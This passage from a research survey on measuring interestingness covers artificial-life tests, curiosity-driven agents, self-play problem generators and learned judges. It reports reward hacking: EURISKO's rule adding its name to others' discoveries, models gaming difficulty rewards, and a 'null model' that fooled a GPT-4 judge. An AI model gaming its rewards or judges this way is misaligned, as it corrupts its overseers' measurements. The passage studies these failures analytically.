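Alastair Channon's system Geb has a stronger claim. His 2001 paper *Passing the ALife test* reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to meet Bedau and colleagues' criteria. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network that takes input from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate, kill, turn and move forward. Geb has no fitness formula, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

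In every run, the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time, and its members kept one another moving with their signals. Rebels then evolved, which turned to face the circling agents and attacked them. Channon found many of the rebels' networks impossible to understand in detail, and later species were even harder to understand.

Geb can hold only a few species at a time, so its diversity is bounded. It passed because the average age of its components (here, parts of the growth rules) kept increasing. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned that possibility in a footnote but had never observed it.

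Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow drifts away from the real population, so it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real one. And a single component that survives forever is enough to make the average age grow without limit. His revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps. A component gains a point if it survives an interval in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. The median score has to grow, not just the mean. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

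Stout and Spector (2005) tried to break the test with systems that seemed obviously unlike life. They used random drift, fixed fitness formulas, and formulas that changed at regular intervals. None reached class 3. Channon reports that they found simple formulas gave either continuing innovation or lasting components, but not both. This is good evidence that the revised test is hard to pass by accident. But a handful of attempts by two researchers is a weak search, and its failure does not show that every system that passes is interesting.

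*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) extends the test. It defines an interesting new kind of entity as one that contains a newly useful component. After the activity statistics, it adds two steps about complexity, which it measures by the number of different components. The first is to check that a larger world or more memory raises the highest complexity the system reaches, with no known limit to the increase. The second is to work out how fast that maximum rises.

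Geb passes the first of these steps but does badly on the second, because its complexity grows only with the logarithm of its limits. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach only about 53 active genes per agent, compared with about 20,000 genes in a small worm. He calls faster growth a grand challenge for the field.

In theory, a dull system could meet that challenge. Suppose every genome has 30 slots, and an organism has more offspring for each slot that contains the right number. Twenty of the right numbers never change. The other ten change one at a time, at long intervals, and each new number is taken from a hash chain and shortened so that mutation can find it by trial and error. Useful novelty then never stops, because there is always another number to find. Twenty of the 30 useful components are permanent, so the median activity keeps growing, as long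 as random selection in the shadow loses some of them between resets. Complexity grows in direct proportion to the number of slots, which is far faster than in Geb.

Nobody seems to have run exactly this system. It might not pass the test, because short-lived mutants could lower the median, and Stout and Spector's similar experiments with changing formulas did not pass. If it did pass, an endless supply of arbitrary numbers would be enough to pass the test.

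Channon's safeguard is to look at what has evolved as well as at the statistics. This check works poorly for Geb, the only artificial system known to pass the revised test, because its later behaviour is too hard to interpret for anyone to say whether the system is interesting.

In 2019, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed a simpler test that drops the shadow and counts only components whose descendants persist for many generations. Channon objects that components can persist without being useful, and the shadow was meant to detect such cases.

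### Measures that no experiment can compute

These tests use ages, counts and compressed file sizes because a computer can calculate them. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) examines more refined measures. It starts with a weak definition that counts a system as open-ended if, however complex it is now, it will be more complex at some later time. A program that prints every string in order meets this definition for Kolmogorov complexity, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given level.

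Their stronger definition also rules out large drops in complexity along the way. They measure complexity with sophistication, a coarser version of sophistication, and a variant of logical depth, all of which give random strings low scores. The program that prints every string doesn't meet this definition, because it keeps returning to simple and random strings. States of high complexity can still occur as a system evolves, but no general procedure can find them. If an algorithm can determine in advance how a system will develop, the system's complexity can't grow steadily past a certain limit.

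Simulations therefore cannot test these measures directly. An experimenter has to replace sophistication with something computable, and the search then exploits the weaknesses of the replacement. Whether a replacement fails, as zlib size did, or succeeds, the result is not evidence about sophistication itself.

### A rule that took credit for others' work

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO around 1980 to discover new concepts and rules of thumb for finding more concepts. Every concept and rule had a numerical worth, which rose when that concept or rule contributed to something valuable. EURISKO spent more effort on items with high worth, and its rules could create and modify other rules.

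In a 1983 article on EURISKO in *Artificial Intelligence*, Lenat wrote that one of the first rules the program created soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. He eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were difficult to add because EURISKO's rules could alter the program's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat finally moved a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

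The story depends on Lenat's own account. He debugged the program and wrote the account soon after the events, and the mechanism he describes makes sense in a system of this design. But nobody seems to have reproduced the episode independently, and later versions mostly repeat his. The program was unavailable for decades, until its source code turned up in a Stanford archive in 2023.

If the account is right, a very weak optimizer found an exploit that its designer had not expected. The rule changed the record of who had discovered what, so the flaw was in how the program kept that record, not in Lenat's idea of a worthwhile discovery. Even a perfect formula for interestingness would have been open to the same trick if the search could change the stored score.

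### Automated search for artificial life

Recent work uses neural networks to recognize interesting behaviour. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced a system called ASAL in December 2024 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025. ASAL searches through possible simulations and uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers. Frames with similar content get similar lists. One of ASAL's scores rewards open-endedness by favouring simulations in which each frame is as different as possible from every earlier one.

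Kumar and colleagues used this score to search the 262,144 rules of the same general type as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They found rules that, like Conway's, keep producing new patterns. The score is a form of novelty search that uses a learned measure of similarity, so flickering static does not keep counting as new if CLIP represents all static in much the same way.

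The small family of rules also keeps the search from finding high-scoring results that have no life in them, much as the walls of the maze did. A program that could display anything would score better with a slideshow of unrelated photographs. ASAL could not find that solution because no rule in the family produces it.

In January 2026, Kumar and another group of colleagues replaced the fixed score with a succession of opponents. They had a language model write programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to defeat the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, but programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike.

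## Experiments: learning agents that seek novelty or choose their own tasks

A reinforcement-learning agent usually earns its reward from a task, such as points in a game. When points are rare, researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own experience:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β is the weight of curiosity. Without any task reward, the agent simply maximizes a formula for what is interesting.

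### Rewarding surprise

The simplest formula rewards an agent for meeting whatever it predicts badly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a network that predicts what the agent will see next. Let x_t be the image at step t, a_t the action, and φ(x) a list of numbers that summarizes an image. The reward is the squared error of the network's prediction f:

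r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖².

The error shrinks as the network learns a place, so the agent has to move on to keep getting reward. Burda and colleagues tested such agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly with no other reward. When φ kept mainly the features that an agent's own actions affect, the agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both players in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

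Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well because game designers lead players from one new scene to the next, so making progress is nearly the same as seeing new things. The walls of the closed maze helped novelty search in much the same way.

### A television in the maze

An agent that seeks surprise can earn reward by watching noise, as Schmidhuber's first curious systems could. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built a nine-room 3D maze to demonstrate it. The agent got one point for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while those with the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

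The researchers then put a television on a wall and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, which the researchers plotted but did not quantify. After much longer training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, probably because reaching it earned a separate reward.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the effect in a simpler world, a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the border and takes 35,000 steps, and its network learns to predict the pattern from the cell's position. They judged the agent by the network's average error on the left half.

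An agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its final error averaged 7.11 over five runs. A network that guessed mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful about the predictable half. An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35.

Some environments contain such traps by accident. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes agents in a standard set of 3D mazes that learned to fire their guns until they ran out of ammunition, because the shots kept producing prediction errors. With no task reward, these agents scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, compared with 191 for agents with no curiosity reward. Removing the gun hardly helped, and the agents then tended to linger near walls with varied textures, apparently because small movements there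 change the view most.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. A curious agent learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. Its game score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it explored much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

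### Repairs for noise

One fix is to give the agent a prediction task that involves no chance. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network for each image it saw. Each image has only one correct answer, so the error shrinks as the agent sees similar images. With the game's own reward added, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which earlier methods had mostly failed.

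The method still fails if the television has enough different pictures. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a television shows an infinite series of new images and could keep an agent watching forever. Burda and colleagues also mention the objection that a sufficiently powerful learner might copy the fixed network perfectly, even for images it has never seen, and the reward would then vanish everywhere. Ordinary training did not produce such a copy in their test.

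Another repair trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree. With k models, the reward is

r = (1/k) Σ ‖f_i(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where f̄ is their average prediction. Given enough noise to learn from, all the models settle on the same average picture, and the disagreement disappears. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used five models and did better than the prediction-error reward in the maze with the television. The cost is that every model needs training.

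An agent can also estimate how noisy each event is and subtract that from its prediction error. This freed the car in Bank Heist from its trap, although the game score then got worse. But noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent is supposed to go.

The repair closest to Schmidhuber's proposal rewards learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest update:

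r = expected old error − new error,

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Under some assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Information gain measures how far new data change the model's beliefs about its own parameters. It is expensive to calculate directly.

Hou and colleagues compared agents using each repair in a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and displayed random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

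| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Exploration driven by prediction error clearly collapsed. The lead of learning progress over disagreement is less certain, because learning progress's results under noise varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Without noise, learning progress explored less than disagreement or plain prediction error.

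Implementation details also matter. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent that compared its error on an image just before and after training on it ended with an error of 2.94, somewhat worse than moving at random. Training on a random image lowers the error on that image, even though it doesn't help with the next one, so the agent still gets a small reward for looking at noise. They instead trained a second network to estimate the error that would remain after all possible learning, and rewarded the agent only for error above that estimate. This reduced the final error to 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the true noise level.

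However, the predictable half of that grid is as meaningless as the random half. The most successful agent is the one that best memorized arbitrary pixels. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, measures of learning progress usually leave out the size of the model, so the agent isn't penalized for memorizing. The repairs therefore handle noise but not the repeated random table, which is pointless but perfectly learnable. None of these experiments made an agent choose between such a table and something worth learning.

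### Language models that write their own problems

Recent work on language models comes closer to that choice. One copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them. A problem that the solver always or never gets right teaches it little, so many designs reward the writer for intermediate difficulty. *D2Evo* (2026) gives the full reward when the solver's accuracy lies within a chosen band. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards the writer for low marks from a judge model. It also penalizes repetition and checks the format, because rewarding difficulty alone may produce near-duplicates and malformed tasks.

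R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains two models without any human problems or answers. One model writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. The writer's reward is highest when half of the solver's responses give the most common answer, and a penalty lowers it for questions worded like others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions for which that share is between 0.3 and 0.8, treating the most common answer as correct.

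This reward has the same flaw as prediction error. Suppose the question is whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. The solver's answers split about evenly, so s is close to 1/2 and the reward is nearly at its maximum. A question with a missing condition or contradictory assumptions can also split the solver's answers.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that R-Zero drifts towards such questions. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Only 27.6 percent of the questions that R-Zero selected for training in the fifth round were valid, so the filter for intermediate difficulty made the problem worse.

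The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17 percent of the training questions in the first round and 69 percent in the fifth. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it missed much of this repetition and sorted the most common type into 22 separate groups. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that penalties based on wording are not enough.

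*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found a third kind of drift, in which R-Zero's questions became extremely long and were harder mainly because of their length.

*R-Diverse* (2026) prints two questions to illustrate how R-Zero's questions get harder, and they show how easily such flaws escape notice. The first asks for the smallest positive n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The second, from the next round, asks for the smallest positive perfect cube whose digits multiply to a perfect square, and the answer is trivially 1.

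Li and colleagues tested whether training on invalid questions harms a solver. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 percent for the other.

Their own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. Let u be the share of the solver's responses that reject a question. The writer's reward is

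- 1/2 − u, which is negative, if more than half of the responses reject it
- min(s, 1 − s) if the question passes this check and is new
- 0 if it passes but repeats another question.

To test for novelty, a fixed copy of the original model checks whether any of eight other questions from the batch is the same task in different words. If 10 percent of the batch shares a question's type, the question has about a 43 percent chance of passing. At 30 percent, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

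| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions, round 10 | 2% | 55% |
| Average mathematics score, round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

The original model scored 46.2, so ten rounds of R-Zero made it much worse. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without its validity check, and declined more mildly without its novelty check. A stricter novelty check, with sixteen comparisons, produced more varied questions but lower scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter check suppressed harder versions of familiar problems.

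### Theorems padded with alternatives

Formal theorem proving rules out the coin question. The writer states a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and earns nothing unless the solver finds a correct proof. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,323 target theorems. For each target it had not yet proved, the writer produced a simpler related theorem as a stepping stone. Its reward was

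(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of eight proof attempts that succeed and g is a quality score from a third copy of the model, called the Guide. The first factor is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of its batch.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected value of the first factor is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, ignoring the rule about easy theorems. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26 percent. Without the Guide, a theorem therefore scores best if the solver proves it about one time in four, regardless of why the other attempts fail.

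When Bailey and colleagues ran a version without the Guide, the writer increasingly produced theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", often with many unrelated parts. Fewer than 10 percent of the target theorems have such conclusions, but the share among the new theorems rose above 80 percent and eventually approached 100 percent. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems were provable and suitably difficult, but they did little to help the solver prove the target theorems.

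The Guide scores relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and adds as many as 3 more points for a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the score to zero. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about the same length as the targets and had about as few alternatives. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers wrote the rubric after reading flawed theorems from a long test run, and the rubric explicitly penalizes alternatives.

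The better evidence is that the solver proved more targets with the Guide at every stage of training, though the gain was modest. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1 percent of targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it, and the fits vary by about 1.1 points.

The link to the targets mattered more. In another version, the writer saw no target and had no Guide, although it was instructed to write theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful". It wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without any new theorems.

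Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, respond to the same drift with a measure of diversity. They model mathematics as a network of related theorems and propose a writer that spreads its theorems more widely across it. They also prove that, if the network is well connected, even a writer that moves through it at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, though this result does not address the theorems' value.

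### Difficulty that never runs out

A stronger writer could make a theorem difficult without clutter by stating that some number has a hash beginning with 22 zeros in binary. The proof would be one such number. A solver that tests a million numbers per attempt succeeds about 21 percent of the time, which gives an expected first factor of 0.64, almost the maximum. Practice doesn't help, because a good hash function has no shortcut, so the reward never runs out. The writer can produce endless new versions by changing the hash function slightly, and can add zeros if the solver gets a faster computer.

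The Guide would discourage this puzzle but not exclude it, because under the rubric a theorem unrelated to the target can still score 4 out of 8 if it is short and clear. A useful stepping stone of the right difficulty would score higher, up to 8. But when the target is so far beyond the solver that the writer can't find a good stepping stone, the hash puzzle could be the best option left.

The hash puzzle and the coin question both produce intermediate success rates through luck, so the solver learns nothing from either. The padded theorems are closer to the random table, because the solver can learn to prove them but gains little from doing so. A success rate measures difficulty at one moment and cannot distinguish these cases from a problem worth solving.

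### How hard these systems searched

The models that wrote problems were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. Li and colleagues ran ten rounds with 10,000 candidate questions each. Bailey and colleagues ran about 200 rounds and generated more than 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Their problem-writing model turned to padded theorems only after about four million outputs, and they think earlier studies ended too soon to reveal the problem.

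Some designs have shown no drift. *R-Diverse* reports steady gains over five rounds, with its average mathematics score rising from 49.2 to 56.5. But R-Zero was still improving in its third round, so five rounds is a short trial. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, kept the length and variety of its questions stable. Bailey and colleagues also tried a writer that never trains and so cannot drift, but their solver soon mastered everything that writer could produce.

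The stable systems that kept training the writer all drew on something besides the solver's success rate. R-Few uses a small amount of human material, and *D2Evo* uses real problems of medium difficulty as models for new ones. *R-Diverse* uses separate coding models to detect repeated reasoning. R-Quest learned what a valid question is from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels. *EVE* (2026), a study of models that handle images, found that the writer repeated itself when it had no reward for diversity, and wrote questions that were too easy or too hard when it had no reward for difficulty.

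The Guide's average score stayed high throughout Bailey and colleagues' main run, so there is no sign that the writer found a way around it. But the Guide never learned anything new, and the researchers expect it would have to learn to help with the hardest problems. They could also check progress against a fixed list of targets, which an AI that only sought interesting problems would not have. The supply of solvable new theorems grew faster in the run without the Guide than in the full system, so that run would have looked like a success if they had not also counted how many targets were solved.

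## Experiments and observations: criteria learned from human judgement

The Guide that kept theorem-writing models close to useful stepping stones was a language model using a rubric written by people. Designers can also omit the rubric and ask a language model which of several things is most interesting. Or they can fit a model to people's ratings, or to choices people have already made for their own reasons.

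### A language model that chooses the next task

Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge in OMNI, mainly to improve on learning progress as a criterion. An agent that seeks learning progress could rearrange silverware indefinitely, because it can still learn each slightly new arrangement.

They trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The agents mainly practised tasks on which their success rate had recently changed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given a list of the tasks an agent already did well and predicted which others people would find interesting to learn next. Tasks it labelled boring kept only a thousandth of their weight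 in the random draw that selected tasks for practice.

An agent that followed learning progress alone would spend 86 percent of its practice on boring tasks if it were making equal progress on all 15 interesting tasks and all 90 boring ones. A filter that made no mistakes would cut this to 0.6 percent. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that followed learning progress alone or practised tasks at random, in Crafter and two other simulated worlds.

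This was a mild test of the judge. The boring tasks were repeats with a different number, so GPT-3 only had to detect the repetition. The agents were also rewarded for completing tasks, not for getting GPT-3 to rate a task as interesting. The same is largely true of OMNI-EPIC, a 2025 successor by Zhang and others in which a language model writes new environments as computer code. The model can invent tasks without limit, but no training rewards it for inventing tasks that fool the judge.

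Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. A task that teaches a person something need not teach a machine anything, because the two learn differently and already know different things. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn. It may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end in fields that people have not explored.

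OMNI partly answers this objection, because it measures learning progress on the agent itself and uses the language model only as a second filter. The filter can still discard a task that would have taught the agent a lot. This matters more if the goal is for the machine to learn as much as possible, since human taste is only a rough guide to that. Human taste is much closer to the goal if the machine is meant to produce things people value.

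### What mathematicians single out

Mathematics is a good place to test a learned criterion, because theorems and proofs are explicit and mathematicians leave many records of which results they care about. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used these records instead of a survey. A theorem counts as interesting to a group if the group has singled it out, for example by giving it a name. The model assumes that the chance of this rises with a weighted sum of the theorem's features:

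Pr[group c singles out x] = F(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)),

where φ₁ to φ_K are the features, the weights describe what the group cares about, and F is an increasing function.

The main data are 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, the largest library for the proof language Lean. Contributors had marked 3,205 of them as main results of their files. Curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, include 414, and 1,684 have a name in their documentation. The three groups barely overlap. Each theorem's features include the length of its statement and proof, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, the range of subfields its proof draws on, and how improbable its statement is under a language model.

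The table gives the probability that a theorem someone singled out ranks above one from the same subfield that nobody singled out. Guessing would score 0.5. The language-model judge is Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model.

| Ranking by | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
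| All features known once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the combination. When the judge was also given the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named results and better on curated lists, apparently because its judgements reflect which theorems people teach and survey.

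Different groups also largely agreed on what is interesting. A single set of weights kept between 91 and 99 percent of the predictive power of weights fitted to each group separately, and giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors have stable tastes, but the differences between them are small compared with what they share. Both the judge and the features did at least as well on papers posted after the release of the language models involved, so the predictions do not depend on the models having been trained on text about famous results.

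This is good evidence that a model can learn a real and fairly general human preference. But a high average score is weaker evidence about the very top of the ranking, which is the only part a maximizer uses. Only one Mathlib theorem in 74 is marked as a main result. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking accuracy of 0.813 means that only about one in six theorems in the top 1 percent would be marked. Some of the unmarked ones may also be interesting.

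The method works much less well for definitions. The features rank main definitions above others only 61 percent of the time, and the judge does so 55 percent of the time. Later use is a better predictor, at 68 percent. Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible, which is not visible when someone first writes them down. An optimizer searching for new concepts would therefore have little to guide it.

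### Close variants and padded proofs

Gangloff did not maximize the learned score, but one experiment comes close. A language model took theorems that people had singled out and wrote dull variants of them, including special cases, weaker versions and routine generalizations. Gangloff discarded the variants that a prover could not prove, then tested whether the features could pick out the original in each of 1,467 groups.

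With trivial variants removed, the features ranked the original first in 62 percent of groups, compared with 45 percent for the judge and 26 percent for a random choice. Nearly all of this success came from how well a statement fitted the preceding text in its file, which the file's author had written to lead up to the original. Without this information about fit, and with the trivial variants back in, the features ranked the original first in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for a random choice.

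Even that remainder did not carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff left one kind out of the training data and removed the features that count a theorem's arguments, the fitted weights scored the original above a weaker version in 55 percent of pairs, above a generalization in 56 percent, and above a special case in only 16 percent. An optimizer using those weights would tend to replace good theorems with special cases of them.

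The weights for ordinary theorems have a more obvious weakness, which is that they depend on the proof as someone wrote it, and that need not be the shortest proof. They favour long proofs of short statements and proofs that rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Adding a needless detour through a deep theorem from another subfield could therefore raise the score of a trivial fact, because its proof would then rest on the whole chain of results beneath that theorem.

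An optimizer could exploit the same weights with hash chains. The claim that the billionth term of a particular chain begins with a zero fits on one line, but if it is true, a proof that writes out every round is enormous. Gangloff makes the general point that a routine computation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

Each feature enters the score as a percentile within its subfield, which gives some protection. Once a proof is longer than all the others, making it longer doesn't raise its score. But as with a capped reward, padded theorems can still tie with great ones on these features. A language-model judge would presumably reject the crudest padding, which is a good reason to combine such a judge with the feature score.

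### Measures evolved to rediscover a textbook

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used a learned measure of interestingness to direct a search. Their agent starts with a few definitions and builds new concepts and conjectures from them, while a prover tries to prove or disprove the conjectures. The agent uses the measure, a short Python program, to choose which concepts to develop.

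Each measure was a program, and the researchers searched for good ones by simulated evolution, using a language model to rewrite the most successful. A program's fitness was how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems its agent rediscovered. The list was based on an introductory number theory book, so human judgement entered through the selection of material in the book.

The agent started from basic arithmetic and had 60 seconds per run. When it chose actions at random, it found an average of 4.4 listed items. The best handwritten measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to construct, raised this to 8.6. Measures that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt averaged 6.5. The best evolved measures averaged between 22 and 24, depending on the method, and led the agent to powers and prime numbers.

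The winning measures also scored the concept "equals" far too highly, probably because it is essential at the beginning, and the agent then produced many redundant or vacuous statements. The fitness score only weakly discouraged this, since a useless statement did no more than take up the agent's time.

The list is hard to exploit because a run earns points only for items that people had already chosen. In this way it resembles the formula that rewards an exact copy of one sonnet. The list can train a measure, but it cannot reward a discovery that is missing from the book. To judge such a discovery, the agent has to rely on the evolved measure, and neither the list nor the experiment shows how well that measure works on unfamiliar mathematics.

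### Ratings of problems by people and models

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people. They asked 63 people with an interest in mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and gave the same problems to 12 language models. The 18 problems included a deliberately dull one, 28 + 13.

The models' ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in the average human ratings. The average ratings from one half of the human raters accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other half's averages, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as a second group of people did.

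No single model reproduced the range of human opinion. Turning one half of the human ratings for a problem into the other half would mean moving each rating by 9.5 points on average. For single models, the distance from the human ratings ranged from 12.4 to 21.9 points. The closest was Mistral 7B, a small and rather weak model, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest away. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to 9.1 points.

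The ratings also differ in how closely they follow difficulty, which seems more important for optimization. Difficulty explained 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but 90 percent or more for the reasoning models. An optimizer that wrote problems to get high ratings from such a model could succeed just by making them hard, and the experiments with problem-writing models show that there are many pointless ways to make a problem hard.

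Mishra and colleagues also had three of the models write 90 problems. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, people gave the rest average ratings of about 59 to 63, with no significant difference between the three models. But the models predicted the human ratings of these problems poorly. The best had a correlation of 0.34, which explains only about 11 percent of the variation and could be due to chance.

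Part of this drop occurs because it is easier to agree about a set that includes problems like 28 + 13 than about one in which every problem is meant to be interesting. But an optimizer chooses among candidates of the second kind, so the lower figure is more relevant. Gangloff's variants show a similar drop. The features separate main results from ordinary lemmas across a whole library, but not from their close imitations.

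### Maximizing a learned judge

The clearest measurements of what happens to learned criteria under stronger optimization come from reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train language models. Reward models mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about interestingness.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting human judgements on every output would have been too expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgements, optimized language models against these imitations, and evaluated the results with the original reward model.

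The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one the imitation likes best. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. For this method, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score then followed

true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the imitation, and an ordinary answer scores zero. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero when d is twice as large. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

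For example, suppose the true score peaks when the optimizer picks the best of 1,000 answers, where d is about 2.4. By the formula, the whole gain would disappear when it picks the best of roughly 50 billion, where d is about 4.9. Moderate selection with a learned judge is therefore useful, but a very strong search could undo all the benefit. The problem may be worse with real people than in the experiment, because the imitation and the original were both language models and could share mistakes that a person would notice.

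A search aimed directly at a judge's weaknesses can succeed much sooner. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. The answer's layout confuses the judge about which text to compare, and the researchers used an automatic search to improve its opening words. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a strong model, the null model achieved a win rate of 86.5 percent. The researchers assumed that they could not see the benchmark's questions when they designed the answer.

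GPT-4 is an old judge, and newer ones may well resist this trick. The null model also exploited how the judge received its input more than it exploited the judge's preferences, much as EURISKO's rule exploited the record of discoveries. A developer can fix such a flaw once someone has found it. But while one can work out in advance which object would score highest on logical depth, nobody can do so for a learned judge, so developers mostly learn about its flaws from searches that have already exploited them.

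People can then rate the new outputs and retrain the judge. This puts into practice Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep revising the measure, and it too works only if people react fast enough.

### Judging research and other open-ended work

Retraining helps only if human judgements are consistent enough to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this consistency for research proposals on AI safety. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

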